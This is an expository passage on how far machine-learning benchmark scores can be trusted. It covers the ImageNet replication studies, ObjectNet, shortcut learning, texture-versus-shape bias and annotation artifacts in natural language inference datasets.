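| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

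PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The lower figure is between the results of the 2013 and 2014 winners, so Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress. Yet the ranking hardly changed. PNASNet lost first place to a network that had been fourth, but both had a top-1 accuracy of 72.2% after rounding.

A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one. In percentages, the fitted lines are

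CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

On ImageNet, a model that scored one point higher than another on the old images scored about 1.1 points higher on the new ones.

### Chance, adaptivity or harder pictures

Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the source it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its source. As before, R̂ is the error that someone measures on a test set and R is the expected error on its source. Then

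R̂(S′) − R̂(S) = [R(D) − R̂(S)] + [R(D′) − R(D)] + [R̂(S′) − R(D′)]

The adaptivity gap, R(D) − R̂(S), is how much reusing the old test set has lowered the error measured on it. The distribution gap, R(D′) − R(D), comes from differences between the two data sources. The remaining term, R̂(S′) − R(D′), is sampling error, since the new test set may by chance contain harder examples than is typical of its source.

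Sampling error is too small to explain PNASNet's drop of 10.7 points. For an accuracy p on N images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 10,000 images this is at most 0.5 points, so the 95% margin is at most about one point. The standard error is 0.45 points for PNASNet's new accuracy of 72.2% and 0.17 points for its old accuracy on 50,000 images. The standard error of the difference is √(0.45² + 0.17²), or about 0.48 points, and the drop is 22 times as large.

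The case against adaptivity is based on how the drop varies between models. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If tuning explained their high scores, their advantage over older models should have shrunk on the new images, giving the fitted lines slopes below 1. But both slopes are above 1, even on CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues had thought overfitting more likely. They admit that this doesn't exclude every form of adaptivity, since the slope would be the same if reuse had raised all scores by the same amount. Only a test set drawn at random from the original source could show whether that had happened, and they knew of none.

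The interpretation of a slope above 1 also depends on how one measures the drop in performance. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The random-features model lost 12.5 points, but its error rate less than doubled. The slopes are therefore good evidence that later models were better, but weaker evidence that they were more robust to new data.

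That leaves the distribution gap, which Recht and colleagues found could be large even when the images came from the same source. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One used the ten pictures in each category that workers had marked most often, and models scored 2.1 points higher on it, on average, than on the original images. The other used pictures that at least 70% of workers had marked, and the average was 3.2 points lower than on the original images. On the set with matched selection frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in all three sets, but average accuracy varied by 14 points, about the difference between the best network and the weakest one designed to improve on AlexNet.

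Recht and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble with slightly harder images. The extra difficulty may be specific to machines, since in a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images that the models found hardest.

### A bias in the replication

A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching procedure had itself made the new ImageNet pictures harder. The paper illustrates the problem with a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a large pile of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. Its record then matches a trick coin's, but on the next ten flips it will probably land heads only about five times.

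Selection frequencies based on ten workers are unreliable in the same way. ImageNet's pictures had already been screened, whereas many of the Flickr candidates were poor examples of their category. If eight of ten workers select a picture, that frequency is more likely to be too high by chance for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet picture. Matching the two sets by measured frequency therefore lets in too many Flickr pictures that people find hard to recognize.

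In a simplified model of the process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new dataset follows ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. The number of workers per picture is n, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If α and β are both 2 and ten workers see each picture, 4/14 of the new dataset, or 29%, follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates.

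Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per picture. ImageNet's pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the original experiment ImageNet's had averaged 71% and the new ones 73%. The number of workers also affected results on the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

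Correcting for the bias reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5, and the slope of the fitted line from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

The correction supports the generalization inference, since ImageNet scores seem to be only a few points too high for new pictures that people recognize equally easily. It also weakens the argument against adaptivity a little, because newer models no longer gain more on the new images than on the old. But they don't clearly gain less either, so there is still no sign that progress on ImageNet came from overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining drop is due to adaptivity. Some of it may be further bias, because two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different standards, approved ImageNet's pictures, while only the later group approved the new ones.

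The correction is less reassuring for someone who wants to use a model, because it estimates accuracy on pictures that people find as easy to recognize as ImageNet's. Pictures from a camera trap, for example, are not filtered for ease of recognition. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt made a version of ImageNet by searching captions from the web, without selecting pictures by their appearance. ImageNet models did significantly worse on it. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how ImageNet's pictures were selected, since people who judge whether a picture fits a category favor stereotypical ones.

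### Photographs taken for a test

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), moved further from ImageNet by having workers take new photographs of objects in their own homes. The instructions randomly varied the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its side or a teapot might stand in the bathroom. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

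On the categories the two datasets share, models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The objects in ObjectNet were mostly centered and in full view, which should have made them easier to recognize. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that these objects do not reliably appear in their usual settings and poses. ObjectNet has no training set, and its creators forbid developers to train on the test images, so that a high score cannot come from learning the dataset's peculiarities.

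Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the pictures show several objects and that the models had been given the whole scene. When he isolated the object, accuracy rose by around 20 to 30%. He still concluded that the models "suffer drastically" on ObjectNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that even an improvement of 30% would leave a gap of at least 15% between accuracy on ObjectNet and on ImageNet. It also recommends measuring human performance on ObjectNet to show how much of the gap comes from pictures that people also find hard.

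The drop on ObjectNet therefore depends partly on how researchers present the pictures, but it remains large after the correction, unlike the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet set. A developer who expected a household robot to name objects as accurately as it did on ImageNet would have been badly wrong.

### Rankings and absolute scores

People may trust benchmark scores to predict which models will do better on other data, or to predict roughly what each model's error rate will be there. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, the rankings held but the absolute scores fell. On ObjectNet, models with higher ImageNet scores tended to do better, but all of them did much worse than they had on ImageNet.

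Recht and colleagues sketch a model of how this can happen. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and a classifier is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every accuracy but leaves the order unchanged.

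If the spread of difficulties stays the same, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. PNASNet's fall from 82.9% to 72.2% corresponds to a decrease of 0.36. The same decrease would take ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 66.3% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 42.2%. Their measured accuracies were 67.0% and 44.0%, so a single decrease accounts for most of the drop in networks of very different quality. Recht and colleagues don't claim this is the true explanation. The model assumes that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers, and a ranking can change when they are not.

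Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, scored each on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere, and plotted one accuracy against the other after applying the inverse of Φ to both. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet and its rebuilt test set. It was 0.984 for satellite images, even though the new data came from later years and the researchers counted only each model's accuracy in the region where it did worst. Older methods such as nearest neighbors, which classifies an image by the most similar training images, fell on the same lines as deep networks in the comparisons that included them.

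The relation between accuracy on familiar and new data was less regular for camera-trap pictures. Miller and colleagues tested models on pictures from cameras that had supplied no training data. R² was 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for networks trained only on camera-trap pictures, and the two groups followed different lines. Two networks with the same accuracy at familiar cameras could therefore differ at new ones because of their pretraining. A nature reserve choosing among classifiers can still get useful guidance from their accuracy on other camera-trap pictures, but their ImageNet scores are less useful, given the flat slope that Fang and colleagues found among the better networks.

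The pattern did not hold at all on Camelyon17, a medical dataset of lymph node tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. A model has to decide whether an image shows a tumor. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged results over ten training runs of each model. Artificially altering the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it. A hospital that chose the model with the best test score could easily have chosen one of the worst for its own images.

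Artificial noise can also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise matched the statistical structure of the images. This fits a mathematical model in which they prove that accuracies stay close to a line if the change in the data is unrelated to the classifiers and preserves the shape of the data's variation. But they could not tell in advance which changes in real data would meet these conditions, so a user has to check a ranking on a sample of the new data, which would also provide an absolute score.

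### Rankings after retraining

Rankings can also carry over to networks that developers retrain on their own data. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested this in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* with 16 networks and 12 other datasets. When they trained only a simple classifier on each network's final features, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99. The correlation was 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network and 0.55 when they trained the same designs from scratch on the new data, though it was 0.86 for the larger datasets in that last test.

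These correlations depend on training all the networks on ImageNet in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues first used publicly available versions, and with fixed features they found no significant correlation. Some developers had used training tricks that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point but made the features much worse for other tasks. The damage was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. It was much smaller after fine-tuning, so ImageNet rank is a better guide for choosing a network when the developer also plans to fine-tune it.

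The learned features also helped less on some tasks than the high correlations suggest. On a dataset of car models, the best network reached 93.3% after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. On aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet had helped researchers find a good design, but the features the network learned from it added almost nothing on these two datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether the ranking of model designs depends on ImageNet's particular pictures. They built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size and number of categories but differs as much as possible in other ways. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, its pictures come from a noisy web crawl and were selected by automatically comparing their captions with the category, without human judgment. Salaudeen and Hardt trained well-known designs from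 scratch on this dataset, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. The relative size of each improvement over earlier designs was also similar.

This is the strongest evidence that a decade of competition on ImageNet identified better designs for image recognition, not just better ways to fit one collection of photographs. It applies to designs that developers retrain on the new data. A hospital or nature reserve that installs a finished classifier is using one trained network on data from another source, so the results from ObjectNet and Camelyon17 are more relevant there.

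## Shortcut learning

A model can classify held-out images correctly for reasons that have little to do with the objects in them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use this to explain how networks could match people on ImageNet and still fail when objects appeared in unusual places or poses, as in ObjectNet.

### Sorting rules by the tests they pass

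A trained classifier follows a decision rule, which assigns a category to every possible image. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules by the data on which they work:

| Decision rule | Training data | New data from the same source (i.i.d. test) | Other data on which the intended rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
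| Intended | works | works | works |

A shortcut is a rule that passes an ordinary benchmark but fails where the intended rule would succeed. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution" (o.o.d.) for data that differ systematically from the training data.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed the same pattern. When position no longer indicated the object, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes.

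A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, as would a rule that counts white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the same answers on pictures from the original source, so no number of them could show which rule the network follows. Placing the shapes at random positions would expose the location rule, and varying their sizes at random would expose pixel counting.

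### A background rule that beats a shape rule

In photographs, a cue is usually an imperfect predictor of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts, gives the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Photographs of waterbirds often have water in the background.

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of its images show either a waterbird with water behind it or a landbird without. A rule that labels the bird "waterbird" if there is water behind it and "landbird" if there is not would score 95%. A rule that uses the bird's shape and is right on 90% of images, whatever the background, would rank below it on the leaderboard.

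Now suppose a rescue center photographs its birds in front of a pond or a lawn, whichever is closer, so that background and label agree only half the time. The background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 90%. The background rule's accuracy always equals the rate of agreement, so it is more accurate than the shape rule only when that rate is above 90%.

The benchmark's statistics are sound, and a larger test set would only confirm that the background rule scores higher. The rule's score is good evidence of how it will perform on new data from the same distribution, but not of how it will perform at the rescue center.

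If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14% of the benchmark's images, and the background rule is right on about two thirds of those. Combining the two rules' answers therefore can't give higher accuracy on this benchmark than using the background rule alone, so training may not produce a rule that uses both cues.

The test images contain some evidence of the problem. On the 5% where background and label disagree, the shape rule is right about 90% of the time and the background rule is always wrong. Anyone who labeled the backgrounds and scored these images separately would see the difference, but they would have to suspect the background first. In the pictures of stars and moons, position and label always agreed, so the same kind of check would have found nothing.

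### Why training favors shortcuts

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. As *Navigating Shortcuts* points out, the network receives only images and labels, with no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. Using any cue that predicts the label reduces the loss.

When several cues would predict the label, which ones a network learns depends on its design, training data, loss function and training algorithm. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the most common loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it finds a simple cue that predicts the label, and that the usual training algorithms favor simple functions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, networks also tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. For instance, reeds may hide half of a duck while the water around it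 is easy to detect.

Large networks can also memorize the exceptions. If 500 of 10,000 training images show a bird in front of the "wrong" background, a network could learn the background rule for the other 9,500 and memorize the 500. It would then reach 100% accuracy on the training data without learning anything general about birds.

Geirhos and colleagues claim that networks always learn the easiest solution. This explains little unless someone can identify in advance which solution is easiest for a given network, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that this is poorly understood. *Navigating Shortcuts* also cites research in which networks learned a shortcut that was not inherently easier than the relevant feature.

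A network's design can rule out some shortcuts. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet and ResNet apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Geirhos and colleagues say that such a network could not have learned to tell stars from moons by their position. Collecting more data is a less reliable remedy, because if the new photographs also show cows on grass, a network can still use the grass to identify the cows.

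### Cows on beaches and coyotes at new cameras

The best-known example of a shortcut is the cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues write that a network may seem to classify cows perfectly but fail when there is no grass, and they cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, by Beery and colleagues. The paper illustrates this with three photographs labeled by a commercial service, Clarifai. The service labeled cows in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but it found no animal in one beach photograph and only a "mammal" in the other. These photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper's main experiment is systematic.

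Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures of 15 classes of animal from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures from those ten on other days and from nine other cameras. All the cameras were in one region, so the species were the same and mainly the surroundings changed.

The network named the wrong animal in 19.1% of the pictures from cameras used in training and in 41.0% of those from new cameras. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. Training on more pictures from the same cameras hardly helped. In a version of the experiment that used pictures cropped to the animals, accuracy at new cameras was 83.0% with half of the training pictures and 83.4% with all of them.

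Cropping the pictures to the animals is also the best check on whether the background caused the extra errors at new cameras. With cropped pictures, the error rate was 8.1% at familiar cameras and 19.6% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 points to about 11, as one would expect if the network had been relying on the scenery. But the error rate still more than doubled at new cameras, a slightly larger relative increase than with the full pictures. A rectangular crop keeps some of the background, as well as the lighting and camera angle. The network clearly depended on something that did not carry over to new cameras, and the scenery was probably only part of it.

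### Texture against shape

Two years before their review of shortcuts, some of the same researchers tested the common assumption that image networks recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

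The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 everyday categories. Four ImageNet networks had classified all of these images correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, combined them into 1,280 cue-conflict images. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was no right or wrong answer.

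The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks and the least accurate on ImageNet, was closest to people.

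To test whether the network's design caused the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues rendered every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They trained a ResNet-50 on this Stylized-ImageNet and tested it on images whose shape and texture came from different classes. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 81% matched the shape. The preference for texture therefore came largely from ImageNet's pictures, in which texture predicts the label well.

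The two versions of ResNet-50 show the same pattern as the bird example, but in real networks. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the standard version, which relied more on texture, had a top-1 accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 60.2% for the version trained on repainted pictures. On the repainted pictures, the standard version's top-5 accuracy fell to 16.4%, compared with 79.0% for the other. A third version, trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, avoided this trade-off and reached 76.7% on ImageNet.

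BagNets provide more direct evidence that ImageNet rewards local cues. These networks classify an image from small patches, without using information about how the patches fit together. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet's validation images. Its error of 13.6% was lower than the 16.4% with which AlexNet won in 2012. Even with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, accuracy was 70.0%. A model that cannot detect an object's overall shape can therefore score well on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score measures object recognition as people understand it.

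### Later models and doubts about the test

Later models chose shape more often. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported a closer match to human preferences than any earlier model's. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested models that combine an image network with a large language model. When asked to choose among the 16 categories, most had a shape share between 53% and 74%, compared with about 60% for CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures with text. One model's shape share ranged from 49% to 72% depending on how the request was worded. The models tested, which included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are old by 2026 standards.

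A model's training affects whether it relies on texture or shape at least as much as its age does. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still finds that conventional convolutional networks favor texture, and that generative models, which learn to produce images as well as classify them, rely much more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mostly classify its own cue-conflict images by texture, and that text guidance during training shifts them toward shape.

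Since 2025, researchers have also questioned whether the cue-conflict test is a valid measure of texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the style-transfer program paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does. The "texture" also contains pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background. Removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

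Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

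| | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |

They conclude that ImageNet networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias toward texture. But their tests did not suppress the two cues equally. By their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling on the finer grid removed more than 80% of the shape information, so shuffling would probably reduce accuracy more even if the networks relied equally on both cues. The comparison with people is safer, because people and networks saw the same images. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the standard ResNet-50's by about 20%. That network therefore depended on texture far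 more than people do, even if it depended still more on local shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the shape share does not show how often a model recognizes either the shape or the texture. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet networks choose from the full list of categories, the answers matched the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When they restricted the choice to a few categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give shape shares of 16% and 40%, so the way answers are counted can change the result as much as switching networks would.

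Kim and colleagues built new images in which shape and texture are both easy to recognize. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. But the new score measures how well a network recognizes each cue in its pure form. A network could recognize both equally well and still classify by texture when the two conflict, so the new figure doesn't refute the old one.

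Researchers have begun to word their claims more carefully as a result. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that its training method moves a network toward shape on the cue-conflict test. It describes this as a change of preference and does not claim that the network relies less on texture. The original finding still holds in a narrower form. Standard ImageNet networks of the 2010s used local detail much more than people do, and their ImageNet scores did not show this.

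### When is a predictive cue a shortcut?

Texture and background predict the label, so it is not obvious why a network should ignore them. People also recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, although Geirhos and colleagues note that people cope much better than networks when the surroundings don't help. Waterbirds do live near water, and if someone's photographs resemble the benchmark, with background and label agreeing 95% of the time, classifying by background works better for that person than classifying by shape.

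*Navigating Shortcuts* defines shortcuts relative to a task. People decide which features are relevant to the task. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is, and a model that relies on such a correlation takes a shortcut. For example, the background is irrelevant when the task is to identify a bird by its own characteristics, but it is relevant when the task is to identify the bird's habitat, and the bird then becomes the shortcut.

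The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and water, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. In most places, a user can expect to find ducks near water in new photographs too, but has no reason to expect the signature.

Texture is a legitimate feature for some tasks. A wheat field or a residential area looks like a repeating pattern from above, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images depended heavily on texture. They also cite a warning from research on skin lesions that pushing networks toward shape may do harm. Even for everyday objects, the cue-conflict test shows that networks differ from people but cannot show that the networks are wrong, because a cat with elephant skin has no correct label.

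Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that whether a network relies on texture or shape matters in practice, because rain, snow and noise destroy texture more easily than shape. Their network trained on repainted pictures withstood most distortions better than the standard one. But Burgert and colleagues cite later research suggesting that repainting may improve robustness even if the network doesn't come to prefer shape. That research also suggests that a preference for shape or texture doesn't reliably predict how well a network performs on new data.

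Adversarial examples, images that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer, are a harder case. According to Geirhos and colleagues' review, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) showed that networks become vulnerable to such changes by learning patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label well. These patterns help a network classify new images from the same source, so it has not simply overfitted. Nothing in the data marks them as less legitimate than ears or wheels. Only people make that distinction, because they expect pictures that look the same to get the same label.

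The review nevertheless treats adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning. This is reasonable for anyone who needs a system to withstand deliberate attacks. Someone who faces no attacks may benefit from the invisible patterns, but a new camera or a different image format could remove them. Nobody could see that loss the way a photographer can see that the water is missing from a picture.

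A hiring tool that Amazon developed had the opposite problem. It relied on gender, a cue that anyone can understand and that may never stop predicting the label. Amazon trained the tool on its past hiring decisions, and the tool learned to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. If Amazon's managers continued to favor men, the tool would match their decisions on new applications too. Gender might therefore not count as a shortcut under the definition in the 2020 review, which requires a rule to fail on other data, but it does under the definition in *Navigating Shortcuts*, because it is irrelevant to finding good employees. Testing the tool against more hiring decisions of the same kind could not have revealed the problem, because the decisions themselves were at fault.

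These cases all support the objection that people, not the data, determine which rule is "intended". Geirhos and colleagues accept this and write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that copying human rules is not always the aim, because in medicine or safety-critical work people may want a system that does better than human judgment.

The objection is a reason not to call a network defective merely because it classifies pictures differently from people, but it is a much weaker defense of trusting a network because of its benchmark score. Someone who plans to use a bird classifier needs to see it tested on the cases that matter to them, such as ducks on lawns and sparrows beside ponds, and doesn't need a theory of the correct way to recognize birds to do that.

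Geirhos and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution tests on which most current models struggle, because these are the most useful for research. Tests chosen this way will overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, just as a benchmark that shows ducks mostly on water understates it.

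## Annotation artifacts in language benchmarks

The cues in photographs mostly come from the scenes themselves, but people often wrote the examples in language benchmarks, and their writing habits added further cues. An annotation artifact is a pattern introduced by a dataset's writers or labelers that gives away the answer. Artifacts weaken the conceptualization inference because a model that picks them up can score well on a test of inference without inferring much.

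### How writers give away the label

The best-studied case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs that Samuel Bowman and colleagues released in 2015. Online workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. The same method, with more varied premises, produced MultiNLI, which GLUE includes under the name MNLI.

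*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with an example from SNLI. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" as the entailed hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" as the neutral one, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as the contradiction.

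All three hypotheses are correct, but the worker wrote the first by removing details, the second by adding a purpose and the third by adding "not". Other workers, also pressed for time, used the same methods, so the wording of a hypothesis often reveals its label.

The instructions may have encouraged this. They included a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" both became typical of entailed hypotheses in SNLI.

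Gururangan and colleagues measured the problem by training a simple text classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. It looks only at which words and pairs of neighboring words a sentence contains. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences, so the classifier should have done little better than always giving the most common label. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% against 35.4% on test sentences from the same kinds of text as the training data ("matched"), and 52.3% against 35.2% on sentences from other kinds.

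| Label | Telltale words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | replace "dog", "guitar" or an exact number with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | add a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | deny the premise, or swap in something incompatible |

"Sleeping" signals contradiction because most premises describe an activity that a sleeping person would not be doing. "Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photographs show dogs. No single word explains much of the classifier's score, since even "sleeping" occurs in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. The length of the hypothesis also helps the classifier, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

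### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They tested three of the best NLI models of the time on both. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI its scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts and are less successful than people had thought.

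The second conclusion is better supported than the first. A model that repeated fastText's answers would get all the easy items right and all the hard ones wrong. DIIN scored 72.7% on the hard items, more than twice what guessing would give, so it must have used other information, either from the premise or from cues that fastText had missed. Other factors, such as odd wording or doubtful labels, may also explain some of the gap between scores on easy and hard items.

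Gururangan and colleagues give two reasons why deleting the easy items may not work. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it would become a new artifact. The easy items also contain real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". The problem is that certain words occur much more often with one label than with the others, even though no item is wrong by itself.

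Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, tried removing giveaway items from the training data only. They searched SNLI for short word patterns that usually go with one label, and built a stricter hard set in which every such pattern in the hypothesis points to a wrong label. They then trained two versions of a network called InferSent, each on 43.8% of the training data. For one version they removed the items with strong giveaway patterns, and for the other they removed the same number of items at random.

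The version without the giveaway items scored 61.5% on the hard set, compared with 56.0% for the other version. On the full test set, it scored lower, at 80.9% compared with 82.8%. On a leaderboard that used the full test set, the network that depended more on the patterns would therefore have ranked higher.

### Ten datasets compared

The obvious explanation for annotation artifacts is that workers wrote their hypotheses to match a label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only version of InferSent on ten datasets, only two of which were written this way. For five others, people labeled existing pairs, and programs generated the remaining three from older datasets.

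| Dataset | Source of the labeled pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote hypotheses for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | workers wrote hypotheses for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | people labeled existing pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | people labeled existing pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SPR | program | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | program | 61.1% | 57.5% |
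| ADD-1, SICK, MPE | people labeled existing pairs | no gain | 85.3%, 56.9%, 42.4% |
| DPR | program | no gain | 50.0% |

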